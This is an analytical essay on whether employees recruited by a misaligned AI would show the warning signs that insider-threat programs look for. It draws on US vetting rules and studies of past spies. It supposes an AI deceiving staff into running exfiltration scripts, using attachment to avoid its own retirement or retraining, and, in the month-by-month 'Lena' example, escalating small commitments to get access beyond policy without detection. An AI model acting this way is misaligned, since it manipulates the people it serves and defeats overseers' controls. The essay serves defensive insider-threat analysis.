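# Would insiders persuaded by an AI show the usual warning signs of espionage?

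## What insider-threat programs look for

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises. Insiders have sold secrets to foreign governments, sabotaged computer systems, leaked files and attacked their colleagues. Organisations with a lot to lose run insider-threat programs, which use staff, rules and monitoring to notice such harm early and stop it. These programs rely heavily on pre-espionage indicators, which are behaviours and circumstances that reviewers have often found in spies' lives before the betrayal, when looking back after an arrest. Typical indicators are a divorce, a missed promotion, an unreported friend abroad, or a new car that the person could not afford on their salary.

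These indicators come from cases where a foreign officer recruited the insider or the insider volunteered. A newer worry is that an AI system might recruit the insider. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might need a person to copy a file out of a secure network or switch off a safeguard, and it could seek that help through weeks of ordinary conversation with someone who has access. Whether that person would show the usual signs, few signs, or different ones depends partly on what the usual signs are and how program staff notice them.

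### Where the information comes from

In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires every US agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contain the order and the national policy that followed it. The policy requires agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, evaluate personnel security information, train employees to recognise and report threats, and gather the results for central analysis. The order prohibits programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

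Central analysis matters because different offices usually hold the relevant facts. Human resources may know about a reprimand and the security office about a trip abroad, but neither fact means much alone. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) covers the 26 minimum standards that agencies have to meet. It lists security, counterintelligence, information technology, the inspector general, law enforcement and human resources among the offices that should take part.

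Background checks are the oldest source. Anyone who needs access to classified information is investigated first. Under the earlier system, investigators repeated the check every ten years for a secret clearance and every five for a top-secret one, according to Joint Base San Antonio, so there were long gaps between checks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, retired these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the interagency body that answers to the President for personnel vetting.

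Continuous vetting has replaced them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) describes it as combining automated record checks, information from the employing agency, and inquiries triggered by a date or an event. When a check finds something, security staff receive an alert, sometimes about a matter that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. The backlog of follow-up investigations from alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, and the Council rated progress on its risk-management goal "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Even with more staff, automated checks could find only what some institution has recorded, so they could detect an arrest or a bad debt but not a change of mind.

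Employees themselves supply much of the rest. The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets vetting policy for national security posts. Directive 3 (Security Executive Agent, 2017) requires people with access to classified information or in sensitive positions to report private foreign travel, any unofficial contact with a foreign intelligence service, and continuing ties of affection or obligation with foreign nationals, including ties that exist only online. They must also report arrests and debts more than 120 days overdue. Holders of top-secret clearances must also report foreign bank accounts and property, marriages, new cohabitants, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, even an inheritance. Someone who means to spy will presumably leave things out, but failure to report is itself a security problem and can lead to the loss of the clearance.

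The same directive requires cleared staff to report concerns about one another, including unwillingness to follow rules, unexplained affluence or heavy debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of government computers. Apparent mental health problems must be reported only if there is reason to believe they affect the person's ability to protect information.

The remaining source is user activity monitoring, which records what each identifiable user does on a computer system. Federal rules require it on every classified system and on unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force. The other sources depend much more on what else is happening in a person's life, but monitoring can detect a large download or an attempt to open files outside the person's job even if no one has noticed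 a change in that person's life.

### Four families of indicators

Most pre-espionage indicators that concern the person fall into four families.

Stressors are events that strain a person, such as divorce, debt or a missed promotion. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers quote Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage. His mother died suddenly, and his wife then fell ill with cancer. By his own account, he did most of his spying during the three years of her illness.

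A grievance is a person's sense of having been wronged, usually by their employer or the government. Before the American general Benedict Arnold defected to the British in 1780, he wrote to Congress portraying himself as a victim and sent George Washington a disgruntled letter. In a later article, Shaw defines disgruntlement as levels of anger, blame and victimisation that differ significantly from those of a person's peers, and describes software that searches employees' messages for it.

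The category of foreign contacts covers relationships, travel and loyalties that could give another country influence over the insider. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, spent a year of college in Madrid, where, according to Shaw and Sellers, Cuban intelligence may have recruited her.

Changes in lifestyle or finances are the warning signs best known from spy fiction. For example, a clerk might suddenly pay off a mortgage in cash, or a sober colleague might begin to drink heavily. Debt is also a warning sign, as well as a stressor that can give someone a reason to sell secrets.

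US rules treat these families very unequally. Directive 4, also from the Security Executive Agent (2017), contains the thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, that officials called adjudicators use to decide who may get or keep a clearance. Adjudicators must weigh all reliable information about a person, favourable and unfavourable, and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The table shows how Directives 4 and 3 treat each of the four families.

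| Family | Directive 4: who may hold a clearance | Directive 3: what cleared staff must report |
|---|---|---|
| Stressors | No guideline of their own. Job loss, a medical emergency, death or divorce can excuse debts that followed | No general duty. Some consequences count, such as bankruptcy or treatment for alcohol or drug use |
| Grievances | No guideline of their own. The nearest conditions are sympathy with people who use illegal means to avenge perceived wrongs by government, and disruptive behaviour | No duty by name. Colleagues report unwillingness to follow rules |
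| Foreign contacts | Guidelines B (foreign influence) and C (foreign preference) | Close or continuing ties, contact with foreign intelligence, private travel |
| Lifestyle and money | Guideline F (finances, including unexplained affluence), with G and H for alcohol and drugs | Colleagues report unexplained affluence, heavy debt and alcohol abuse. Top-secret holders report gains of $10,000 or more |

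The rules are therefore most detailed where a paying foreign recruiter would leave traces. They treat stressors mainly as mitigating factors, which is humane and probably sensible, since most people who lose a job or a spouse never betray anyone. For the same reason, adjudicators may not hold mental health counselling, on its own, against an employee. The rules consider grievance only indirectly, when it turns into misconduct or extremism.

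Two further guidelines cover conduct on the job: Guideline K deals with mishandling protected information, and Guideline M with misusing computer systems, for example by moving sensitive files onto an unauthorised device. Both could apply to any insider, whatever the motive, but only after the misconduct has begun. Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, comes closest to addressing what a person believes. Its drafters acknowledged that no positive test for allegiance exists, and instead listed outward signs that it is lacking, such as support for sabotage or espionage.

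### The critical pathway

Unlike a list of indicators, Shaw and Sellers' critical pathway model puts the indicators in order and explains how one leads to another. They drew it from studies of past spies, saboteurs and violent employees. The model has four elements that build towards a hostile act.

The pathway begins with personal predispositions, the traits or histories that people bring to the job: a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, earlier rule-breaking, ties to hostile or criminal groups, and sometimes unusual travel. Shaw and Sellers consider this step necessary: "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." They add that only a small minority of people with such predispositions become a danger. If an AI can persuade well-adjusted people, the pathway's first step would be missing in those cases.

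The second element is stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial. Welcome events can be stressors too, since a promotion also demands adjustment. In this model, stress mostly harms people who already have the predispositions, whom it "squeezes" and makes disgruntled.

The next category is concerning behaviours, which other people can in principle see, such as quarrels with colleagues, lateness, security violations, unreported foreign travel and financial misconduct. It also includes predispositions that emerge during employment. For example, a friendship with a hostile group is a predisposition if it began before the job and a concerning behaviour if it began afterwards.

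The fourth element is the organisation's own response. Managers may overlook the behaviour, investigate it badly, or dismiss the person so abruptly that a grudge turns into a plan. Colleagues often add to the problem by keeping quiet, because they fear retribution or do not want to ruin someone's career. The hostile act comes next, and the person usually prepares for it through research, rehearsal, attempts to gain access and efforts to hide.

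Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave a large amount of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had long-standing connections to hackers, and then went through family disruption, lost jobs and difficulties in military service. The concerning behaviours included posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility and reacting violently to performance counselling. The Army disregarded a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning, and later took away Manning's weapon but left access to classified systems in place.

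The elements accumulate in roughly this order. Very few employees ever show all of them, and a good intervention can take even those few off the pathway. Shaw has since added stressors that affect whole organisations or communities, such as mergers and the COVID-19 pandemic. One of these is "social identity stress", which arises when an employee's norms conflict with the employer's. He also added immaturity, in the form of naivety and gullibility, to the predispositions. Both additions make the model fit a person who has been talked into something better than it did before. It now covers an employee who comes to think the employer is doing wrong, even if that employee has no debts or failing marriage.

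Shaw and Sellers propose the pathway for assessing people who have already come to the attention of security staff, not for detecting insider threats. They concede that nobody has firmly shown that they can predict who will do harm.

### What staff at AI companies have to disclose

The insiders who matter most to a misaligned AI may well work at the company that built it, and the rules above would not cover many of them. Directive 3 applies to people, including contractors, who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive government position. Private industry alone has more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. These employees also undergo continuous vetting, and under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) they must submit an updated personal questionnaire every five years. DCSA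 says their employers must run their own insider-threat programs, with a senior official in charge, staff training and network monitoring.

An AI company that does classified work will have some staff in this position. A researcher there without a clearance or a sensitive post has none of these federal duties, however valuable the systems they can access. Directive 3 does not require that researcher to report a foreign partner, a trip or a windfall, or require colleagues to report sudden wealth. The company can ask for some of this information through its contracts and policies, but it decides how much to ask and how far to check. Government help for such firms is advisory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) reports on one example, a January 2026 guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency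 wrote for operators of critical infrastructure and that other private organisations can also use.

So an AI company probably starts out knowing less about its employees' private lives than a federal agency does, and relies more on what it can see on its own systems. It is unclear whether rules written around foreign nationals and foreign intelligence services would require employees of either to report conversations with an AI.

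### Three ways an AI could win an insider's help

The Defense Department definition of an insider that Shaw and Sellers use covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The distinction matters a great deal when the other party is an AI system that a person talks with repeatedly, at work or in private. Such a system could get an insider's help in at least three ways, illustrated here with hypothetical examples.

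An AI could deceive an insider about what an action does. Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant to fix a slow backup job, and the assistant writes a script that also copies files to an outside server. An engineer who runs that script in good faith is an unwitting insider, someone who causes harm while believing the work is legitimate.

An AI might also convince an insider that the act is right. Suppose an employee spends months discussing the employer's safety record with an AI, comes to believe that the company is hiding a danger, and decides to smuggle out material that the rules forbid anyone to remove. The persuasion may well be goal-framed, meaning that it presents the act as serving an aim the employee already held, in this case protecting the public. The employee is a witting insider, one who knows that he or she is breaking the organisation's trust. This is true even if the AI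 lied about the danger, because the employee still understands what the act is despite being wrong about the reasons for it.

An insider could also act out of attachment to the AI. Some people come to depend on an AI system for comfort or companionship at the expense of other relationships. If such a person learned that the company planned to retire or retrain the system, they might copy it or obstruct the work to save it. This insider would also be witting, but wouldn't need to believe they were serving the public good.

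Conviction and attachment can easily mix, since people tend to believe those they are fond of. They are still worth separating from each other and from deception, because whether the usual warning signs appear may depend on the route. The deceived engineer has no motive and nothing to hide, so it is hard to see what a background check or an attentive colleague would find. The convinced employee has a quarrel with the employer, which may or may not show as a grievance. Someone attached to an AI may have turned to it out of loneliness or loss, which would be at least one ordinary stressor that a program could notice.

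As of early October 2026, there is no publicly known case of a misaligned AI recruiting an insider by any of these routes. Any answer therefore has to rely on related evidence from human spies, experiments on how well AI systems persuade, and people who acted after long conversations with chatbots. The indicators and the critical pathway describe human spies, who betrayed an organisation for other people or for reasons of their own. How much of either applies to insiders persuaded by an AI is an open question.

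## The case that the usual signs would appear

The simplest view is that people betray an organisation because of a troubled personality, a crisis in their lives, and disaffection with their employer or country, all of which exist before anyone approaches them. On this view, a recruiter only provides an opportunity, so it shouldn't matter much whether the approach comes from a foreign officer, a friend or an AI system. Colleagues could notice the same warning signs in each case, such as debts, divorces and grudges.

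If this is right, a misaligned AI would have to recruit from the same small group that foreign intelligence services look for. It might seek them out, since people in crisis are presumably easier to win over. Insider-threat programs already watch for such people, so they would not need to change much.

The research supporting this view covers people who spied for foreign governments, leaked to the press or stole military material, and the recruiters it describes are human. Applying the findings to an AI is an inference that holds only if human recruiters contribute as little as the argument assumes.

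### Personality, crisis and opportunity

*Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, provides the psychological basis for the argument. It describes three elements that together lead someone to spy: personality, crisis and opportunity. Wilder uses "spy" to cover both espionage and leaking.

According to Wilder, psychologists who study spies keep finding psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. Psychopathic people seek thrills and readily exploit others, narcissistic people feel entitled, and immature people struggle to separate fantasy from fact and think little about consequences. Grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance, tends to accompany the other three traits. Wilder acknowledges that many people have some of these traits and never do anything wrong, usually because something else in their personality keeps the traits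 in check, such as empathy, logical habits of mind or respect for rules. She argues that these restraints are weak in spies.

The crisis has to feel so urgent that the person loses perspective and thinks only of ending it. Poor judgement often helps cause the crisis, which then makes the person's judgement worse, until they are ready to take any relief offered.

Opportunity means finding a safe recipient for the secrets. Wilder thinks new technology has changed this element the most. Would-be spies can find customers online, news organisations invite anonymous leaks through their websites, and intelligence services can search for likely recruits much as retailers search for likely buyers. Yet she says personality matters as much as it did before the internet, and a crisis is still integral to the decision to spy. This part of her account best supports expecting the usual signs. If the internet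 made it far easier to find a recipient without changing what kind of person looks for one, an AI that offers itself as a confidant and accomplice may do the same.

However, Wilder does not claim that the crisis has to be visible. Friends and colleagues may well notice a looming bankruptcy, a dismissal or a divorce, but they may miss a kind of crisis she considers equally acute, such as rage over an old slight that a person has carried in silence for years. A crisis can therefore fit her theory without producing signs that an insider-threat program could see. The theory is also hard to refute, because a reviewer who finds no crisis in a spy's life can always suppose a hidden one.

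Wilder also thinks that the internet can weaken the counterweights in healthy personalities, often when anonymous strangers validate one another's extreme views and encourage bad behaviour. A patient AI that agreed with everything its user said could plausibly have the same effect. In that case, the conversations would have created some of the trouble in the insider's personality. The effect could also go the other way. She notes that some people in crisis find others online who ease their loneliness and steer them away from breaking the law.

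Wilder's 2017 article is also limited to self-serving spies, whom she distinguishes from heroic ones. An employee who smuggles out documents because an AI has convinced them that the public is in danger may not count as self-serving.

### Spies who had no recruiter

If willingness comes before any approach, there should be many spies whom nobody recruited, and there are. The best count comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research office. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed PERSEREC's database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, which was compiled from press reports, biographies and other published accounts. Herbig defined espionage broadly, to include leaks to journalists, theft of trade secrets for a foreign government and illegal exports of military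 technology. She divided the 209 people into those who began between 1947 and 1979, in the 1980s, and between 1990 and 2015.

Volunteers outnumbered recruits in every period. Herbig's figures add up to 207 people whose route into espionage is known, of whom 120 volunteered. Friends or relatives recruited 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, just over a quarter.

These figures show that people often become willing to spy without a recruiter, but not that recruiters succeed only with people who are already willing. An insider persuaded by an AI would resemble the 87 recruits more than the 120 volunteers. It would therefore help to know whether the recruits had fewer debts, divorces and grievances than the volunteers, but Herbig's table of personal crises combines the two groups.

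Herbig describes a second comparison, a 2006 study in which Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Most people in both groups had personal predispositions that added to the risk, and stressful events contributed in most cases. Saboteurs usually act on their own, so the similarity suggests that these signs don't depend on a recruiter.

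In some cases the recruit was mistaken about whom the recruiter worked for. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secret information to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who told him it was going to Taiwan. Kuo was working for a Chinese official, in what intelligence officers call a false-flag operation. He paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas, covered his gambling there and suggested he might become a partner in a consulting firm. Bergersen later blamed his actions on addictions to alcohol and gambling. He did not know he was helping China, but a security officer who looked into his life could have found the same weaknesses whichever country received the secrets. An AI that hid its aims from an insider would also be running a false-flag operation.

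Other cases suggest that recruiters can cause some of the warning signs themselves. Wilder says that unscrupulous intelligence services deliberately create crises, for example by running up a target's gambling debts or drawing the target into a risky affair. In 2011, Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, he began taking classified documents home to help with her research, and the following year he asked his wife for a divorce. He disguised the student's identity on his security forms by changing her name to a man's. An investigator could have found an affair, a failing marriage and an undisclosed foreign contact. On Herbig's account, though, all three arose from the relationship. They are therefore weak evidence of what an investigator would find if the other party were an AI.

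### How often reviewers found the signs

Herbig's data on motives fit the argument fairly well. Money was the only or main motive for 44 per cent of those who began spying before 1980, 63 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 37 per cent of those who began later. In the latest group, divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, came second at 35 per cent, and disgruntlement was third at 15 per cent. Two-thirds of that group had more than one motive.

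The desire for money may have deeper causes. Herbig cites a psychiatrist, Charney, who interviewed three convicted spies and concluded that the usual underlying motive is an intolerable fear of failure. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, later said he had wanted the money because it showed that "Rick Ames was not a failure." An AI that offered admiration might appeal to the same need without paying anyone. But three interviews are weak evidence for a general theory, and convicted spies have reasons to present themselves sympathetically.

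Herbig also writes that espionage often begins after a personal problem grows into a crisis over several months and one more event pushes the person to act. Someone going through an expensive divorce, for example, may turn to spying only when another lawyer's bill arrives.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, examined a narrower set of cases in more detail. It covered 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission, were arrested after 19 November 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. The team collected public information on 392 variables. Two researchers coded each case independently, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. The team compared each person's behaviour before arrest with the 13 guidelines for holding a clearance, which they broke down into 75 specific conditions.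 They also looked for ten signs from behavioural threat assessment, a method that police and security staff developed to prevent attacks.

The table shows how often each study found some of the familiar signs. One person can appear in several rows.

| Sign | 209 people who spied, 1947–2015 | 83 people who took military material, 1985–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Money trouble | 68 had trouble with debt | 21 met at least one condition in the financial guideline |
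| Relationship trouble | 20 had marital problems, 20 began an affair, 19 separated or divorced | 8 had a relationship problem that contributed to the decision |
| Trouble at work | 16 had a conflict, at work or elsewhere, that set off the espionage | 20 had a problem at work that contributed to the decision |
| Bereavement or other loss | 7 lost a relative or close friend | 4 had a loss that contributed to the decision |
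| Foreign ties | 85 had foreign relatives | 44 had a risky foreign contact other than a handler |
| Unexplained wealth | 44, during the espionage | 8, before arrest |
| Changed or worrying behaviour | 16 behaved very differently before the espionage | 32 worried someone before arrest |

Debt, the most common personal crisis in Herbig's data, appears in only a third of cases, and marital problems appear in about a tenth. Jaros and colleagues recorded 32 life events that contributed to a decision to steal, so at most 39 per cent of their cases involved such an event. The two studies also disagree about money. Jaros and colleagues concluded that people who stole for money mostly did so out of greed, not debt. Part of the difference may come from the coding, since Jaros and colleagues looked for the specific financial conditions that count against a clearance, such as being unable or unwilling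 to repay debts.

In Herbig's latest group, 39 of 67 people had business or professional relationships or acquaintances abroad, compared with fewer than a fifth in each earlier group. These ties do little to support the argument about AI, however. A relative in Beijing or Havana may help explain why someone spied for China or Cuba, but it is hard to see why it would make anyone more willing to help an AI.

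Jaros and colleagues report a higher overall figure for the ten signs from threat assessment, finding at least one sign in 65 of the 83 cases (78 per cent). But those signs include planning the theft and telling others about it, so the figure does not measure how many people were in visible trouble beforehand.

The figures for the clearance guidelines are even harder to interpret. All 83 people broke the guideline on handling protected information, and 82 broke the one on personal conduct. Such high counts were almost inevitable, because the researchers included anything a person did before being arrested, even the theft itself. For example, 81 people had failed to follow the rules for protecting information, and Jaros and colleagues acknowledge that by then it is probably too late to intervene. Most of the thieves had been active for more than two years when they were arrested, so even signs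 that came before the arrest may have come long after the first theft.

The last row of the table is the most direct measure of whether anyone could see the signs. In 32 of the 83 cases, public sources show that someone noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those the person reported it. In the other 51 cases, public sources don't record anyone noticing.

### Evidence from people who were caught

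Both studies cover only people the authorities found out about. Herbig says other spies undoubtedly remain undiscovered. If visible trouble makes a spy easier to catch, such studies will exaggerate how common visible trouble is among spies.

Ben-Ami Kadish might have been among the spies missing from the database if he had died a few years before the FBI arrested him in 2008. An engineer at a US Army arsenal, he let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement between 1979 and 1985. He took no money. Herbig's account of him mentions no debts, grievances or family crisis, although he had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence. He retired in 1990 and delivered meals to housebound people until his arrest.

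The case of Walter Kendall Myers and Gwendolyn Myers supports the argument better. They spied for Cuba for 30 years out of conviction and without pay, much like an employee who comes to believe that betrayal is right. Before a Cuban official recruited them, each had been through a failed marriage, Walter had killed a teenage girl in a car accident, and both had become disillusioned with American politics. The expected signs were therefore present, but they did not expose the couple. Walter still got a top-secret clearance at the State Department, and the FBI did not begin looking for a spy there until 2006.

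How investigators catch spies may also affect which signs look common. In Herbig's latest group, surveillance accounts for 38 of the 107 known methods of detection, and tips for 24. She notes that the FBI watches the entrances of embassies likely to receive American secrets. Such surveillance will tend to catch people who contact foreign governments, so it may make foreign contact look more typical of insiders than it is. It is less likely to exaggerate debt or divorce, because it doesn't select people for either, and this somewhat supports the case that the usual signs would appear. But officials often conceal how they caught a spy, and Herbig warns that the data on detection have large gaps.

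Hindsight is a different problem, because everyone who wrote about these cases knew how they had ended. After an arrest, reporters and prosecutors search a spy's past for explanations, and an overdue loan that nobody would otherwise have noticed starts to look like a missed warning. The coders then had to judge which motives mattered most, which Herbig calls a subjective decision. Jaros and colleagues had to decide whether a demotion or divorce had contributed to the theft. That judgement would be very hard to make about an employee who had not yet done anything.

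Neither study has a comparison group of similar employees who stayed loyal. Nineteen of Herbig's 209 spies separated or divorced in the six months before they began spying. That rate might be far higher than among colleagues of the same age in the same jobs, or about the same. Without knowing the colleagues' rate, we can't tell from this figure whether divorce is linked to espionage.

### The dispute over the pathway model

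These weaknesses also affect Shaw and Sellers's critical pathway, which draws on the same kind of cases. PERSEREC examined part of the model when the Defense Department wanted to know whether to give psychological tests to most or all job applicants. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research on predispositions and interviewed nine experts on psychological assessment for *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. The preface calls the pathway "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model."

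Baweja and colleagues found that few studies of insiders contain any psychological data, and those that do often rely on assessments made after the event. Much of the remaining research consists of individual case studies, which may not apply to other people. They still concluded that there is "solid evidence" of a link between predispositions and the risk of an insider attack. The traits they identified include narcissism, psychopathy, a tendency towards anger and poor social skills. However, they considered it premature to test every applicant, because testing is expensive and people who want a job may lie about themselves. All nine experts favoured testing more applicants, but none recommended testing all of them.

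People who expect the usual signs to appear can accept most of this criticism. Their claim about AI requires only that people who betray an organisation have usually been in visible trouble first. A descriptive model is enough to support that, even if it cannot identify future traitors.

They can also argue that the low counts understate how many spies had problems. Both PERSEREC studies relied on public sources, which often leave out a person's debts, medical history or quarrels with a manager. When Jaros and colleagues found no sign of a problem, it was often only because nobody had published one. Personnel and investigative files might record many more, and the researchers recommend using them in future studies. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it means that the evidence that spies usually show warning signs has yet to be collected. PERSEREC's published work shows that many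 spies had serious troubles, but not that most had troubles a colleague could see.

The best reply from those who expect the usual signs is that the same kinds of trouble appear in very different betrayals. Researchers have found them among spies who volunteered, spies who acted for money, computer saboteurs and unpaid believers like the Myerses. If a paid agent of Moscow and an angry systems administrator have similar histories, it would be a little surprising if people who helped an AI had entirely different ones. But this reply assumes that the AI would have to rely on people who were already willing. If long conversations can make a content and stable person willing, we can learn little from the similarity among past cases, because few of those people had spent months talking to anyone as patient or available as an AI.

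The argument is most convincing for an insider who becomes attached to an AI after a loss or a long period of loneliness. Wilder considers people especially vulnerable when they find life online more rewarding than the rest of their lives, and such a person's troubles would probably have begun before the AI asked for anything. The argument is less convincing for an employee whom an AI has persuaded that the act is right. Ideology was a motive for 25 of the 79 people in the exfiltration study whose motives are known, and Jaros and colleagues suggest that research on radicalisation might help explain such cases. The argument does not cover an engineer who runs a harmful script in good faith. Baweja and colleagues concentrated on deliberate attacks, and Wilder puts accidental disclosure in a separate category she calls spilling.

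## The case that few signs would appear

Many of the usual warning signs result from how human espionage works. A foreign officer has to find someone with a reason to say yes, reach them, and offer something in return. An AI that an employee already talks with at work may not need to do any of this. People who expect few signs therefore think it could persuade a contented employee without money problems, and cause no change that a colleague would notice or a record check would reveal.

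People who expect few signs disagree with those who expect the usual ones mostly about whether an AI could persuade people who are not already in trouble. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems changed paid volunteers' opinions and sometimes their small actions. None of the volunteers betrayed an employer, so the experiments can support only part of the case.

### What produces each sign

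Foreign contacts are a warning sign of espionage because the recruiter works for another country. The recruiter has to build a relationship, give instructions and collect the material, and each of these can leave a trace, such as a trip abroad or an undeclared friend. An AI could do all its persuading at the employee's desk, through a chat tool the employer supplied. If the plan only needed the employee to change a setting inside the company, the employee would have no material to hand over and nobody to meet. Foreign contacts would still appear if the AI sent the employee to a human accomplice abroad.

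Unexplained money is a warning sign because recruiters often pay. An AI that relies on argument pays nothing, and an employee who acts out of conviction does not need to be in debt first. But an AI could also pay. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people through freelance sites such as Fiverr if a user has given them card details or a login. He also describes RentAHuman, a site built for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. He worries that people who take such jobs might not know they are helping with a crime.

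Paying the insider would bring back the financial signs of espionage. An insider paid enough to justify the risk would have to spend the money, save it or use it to pay off debts, just as a foreign service's paid agent would. A small fee might attract no attention, but it would give a well-paid engineer little reason to risk a career.

Grievances matter in ordinary espionage because they give people a reason to stop being loyal. Goal-framed persuasion could remove the need for a grievance by presenting the act as a service to the employer. For example, an AI might tell an employee who joined the company to make AI safer that a particular access rule is holding up safety work. An employee who breaks the rule for that reason may feel more loyal than the manager who enforces it. Software that searches messages for anger and blame would find little in what this person writes. But this applies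 only while the AI presents the act as helping the employer. An employee persuaded that the company is hiding a danger has a new grievance and may well voice it.

Stressors matter to a human recruiter, who has limited time and good reason to concentrate on people in crisis. An AI that talks with hundreds of employees every day has less need to choose among them. It could still prefer people under strain but would not depend on them. Changes in habits are harder to rule out, since keeping a secret could strain anyone.

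Insider-threat programs also look for departures from a person's routine, such as a new friend at a foreign embassy, which would be unusual for almost anyone. But spending an hour a day with an AI assistant is normal in many jobs, so the conversations in which an AI persuaded an employee would look like routine work.

### Small steps

An AI could lead a contented employee to betrayal gradually, which would be wiser than asking for it outright. It could begin with a request so small that refusing would seem odd, praise the employee for helping, and then ask for a little more. Each time the employee agrees, they also make a commitment. For example, someone who has written that safety matters more than deadlines will find it awkward to refuse a request that the AI presents as following from that statement.

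Psychologists would explain part of this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they notice that their actions conflict with their values. They can relieve it by changing what they do, how they see the action, or what they value. An employee who has shared one restricted document may decide that the rule against sharing it was silly, which leaves less reason to refuse the next request.

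Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a technique of this kind in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In one experiment, AI models used one of eight strategies to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. One strategy, "commitment escalation", works up from smaller commitments to larger ones. It made people 20.6 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The other strategies had similar effects, between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average, so we can't tell whether commitments build up over months.

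In an invented example of a slower version, Lena is a test engineer at an AI company. She is well paid, happy at home and proud of her employer. The company's internal assistant is misaligned in a way nobody has noticed, and it is seeking more access to internal systems than policy allows.

| Month | What happens | What a colleague could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lena uses the assistant to draft test reports. It does this well and tells her that she asks unusually good questions | An engineer using the approved tool |
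| 2 | The assistant asks what she would improve about the company's testing. She writes that deadlines cut tests short | Perhaps a remark about deadlines, which others on her team also make |
| 3 | It suggests that she list the risks that worry her and offers to keep track of them. She agrees, which breaks no rule | An engineer who takes safety seriously |
| 4 | It says it cannot check one of those risks without another team's report. Lena may read the report but not pass it on. She shares it | Nothing in her manner. A record shows that she opened a file she was entitled to open |
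| 5 | It says her manager is under pressure to release the product, and suggests getting the facts straight before raising them. She waits | She says less about testing in meetings, which might look like satisfaction |
| 6 | It asks her to approve wider access for it without the second reviewer that policy requires, so that it can run the tests the company skipped. She approves | The approval, with her name on it and no second reviewer |

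Lena never meets a foreign official, receives money or quarrels with anyone. A background check in month five would find the same things as the one done when she joined. Monitoring or a routine audit could catch the approval in month six, and perhaps the shared report in month four, but only after she had broken the rule.

The engineer in this example is barely a witting insider, since she expects the company to thank her when the tests are done. The example is also simpler than a real case would be, because a real engineer might refuse in month four or casually mention it to her manager in month five. None of the experiments described here followed anyone through a sequence like this one.

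### Ordinary people on the way to harm

Lena doesn't fit the critical pathway well, because Shaw and Sellers hold that well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. A rival model, Multiple Approach Pathways to Insider Threat (MAP-IT), instead treats most insider harm as the result of normal social and mental processes, and it describes three paths.

People on the unintentional path are committed to the organisation but break its rules through haste, habit or ignorance. In MAP-IT, this is the most common path. The ambivalent path covers people with mixed feelings or divided loyalties, such as an analyst who values both her job and a cause that seems to conflict with it. People on the intentional path set out to act against the organisation for their own benefit, for revenge, or to help an outside group. Insiders can move between paths as their circumstances change.

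In this model, ambivalent people are probably the most open to persuasion. Most societies respect whistleblowers, for instance, and an outsider or an AI could exploit that respect by presenting a leak as a public service. Lena might have started on the unintentional path and become ambivalent once the assistant persuaded her that her loyalty to the company conflicted with her loyalty to its rules.

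MAP-IT helps explain how an untroubled person could cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Its lists of risk factors are hypotheses, and its case studies illustrate the paths without testing them. It also lists money problems and a toxic workplace among the possible causes of ambivalence, and many people on that path would therefore still show the usual warning signs.

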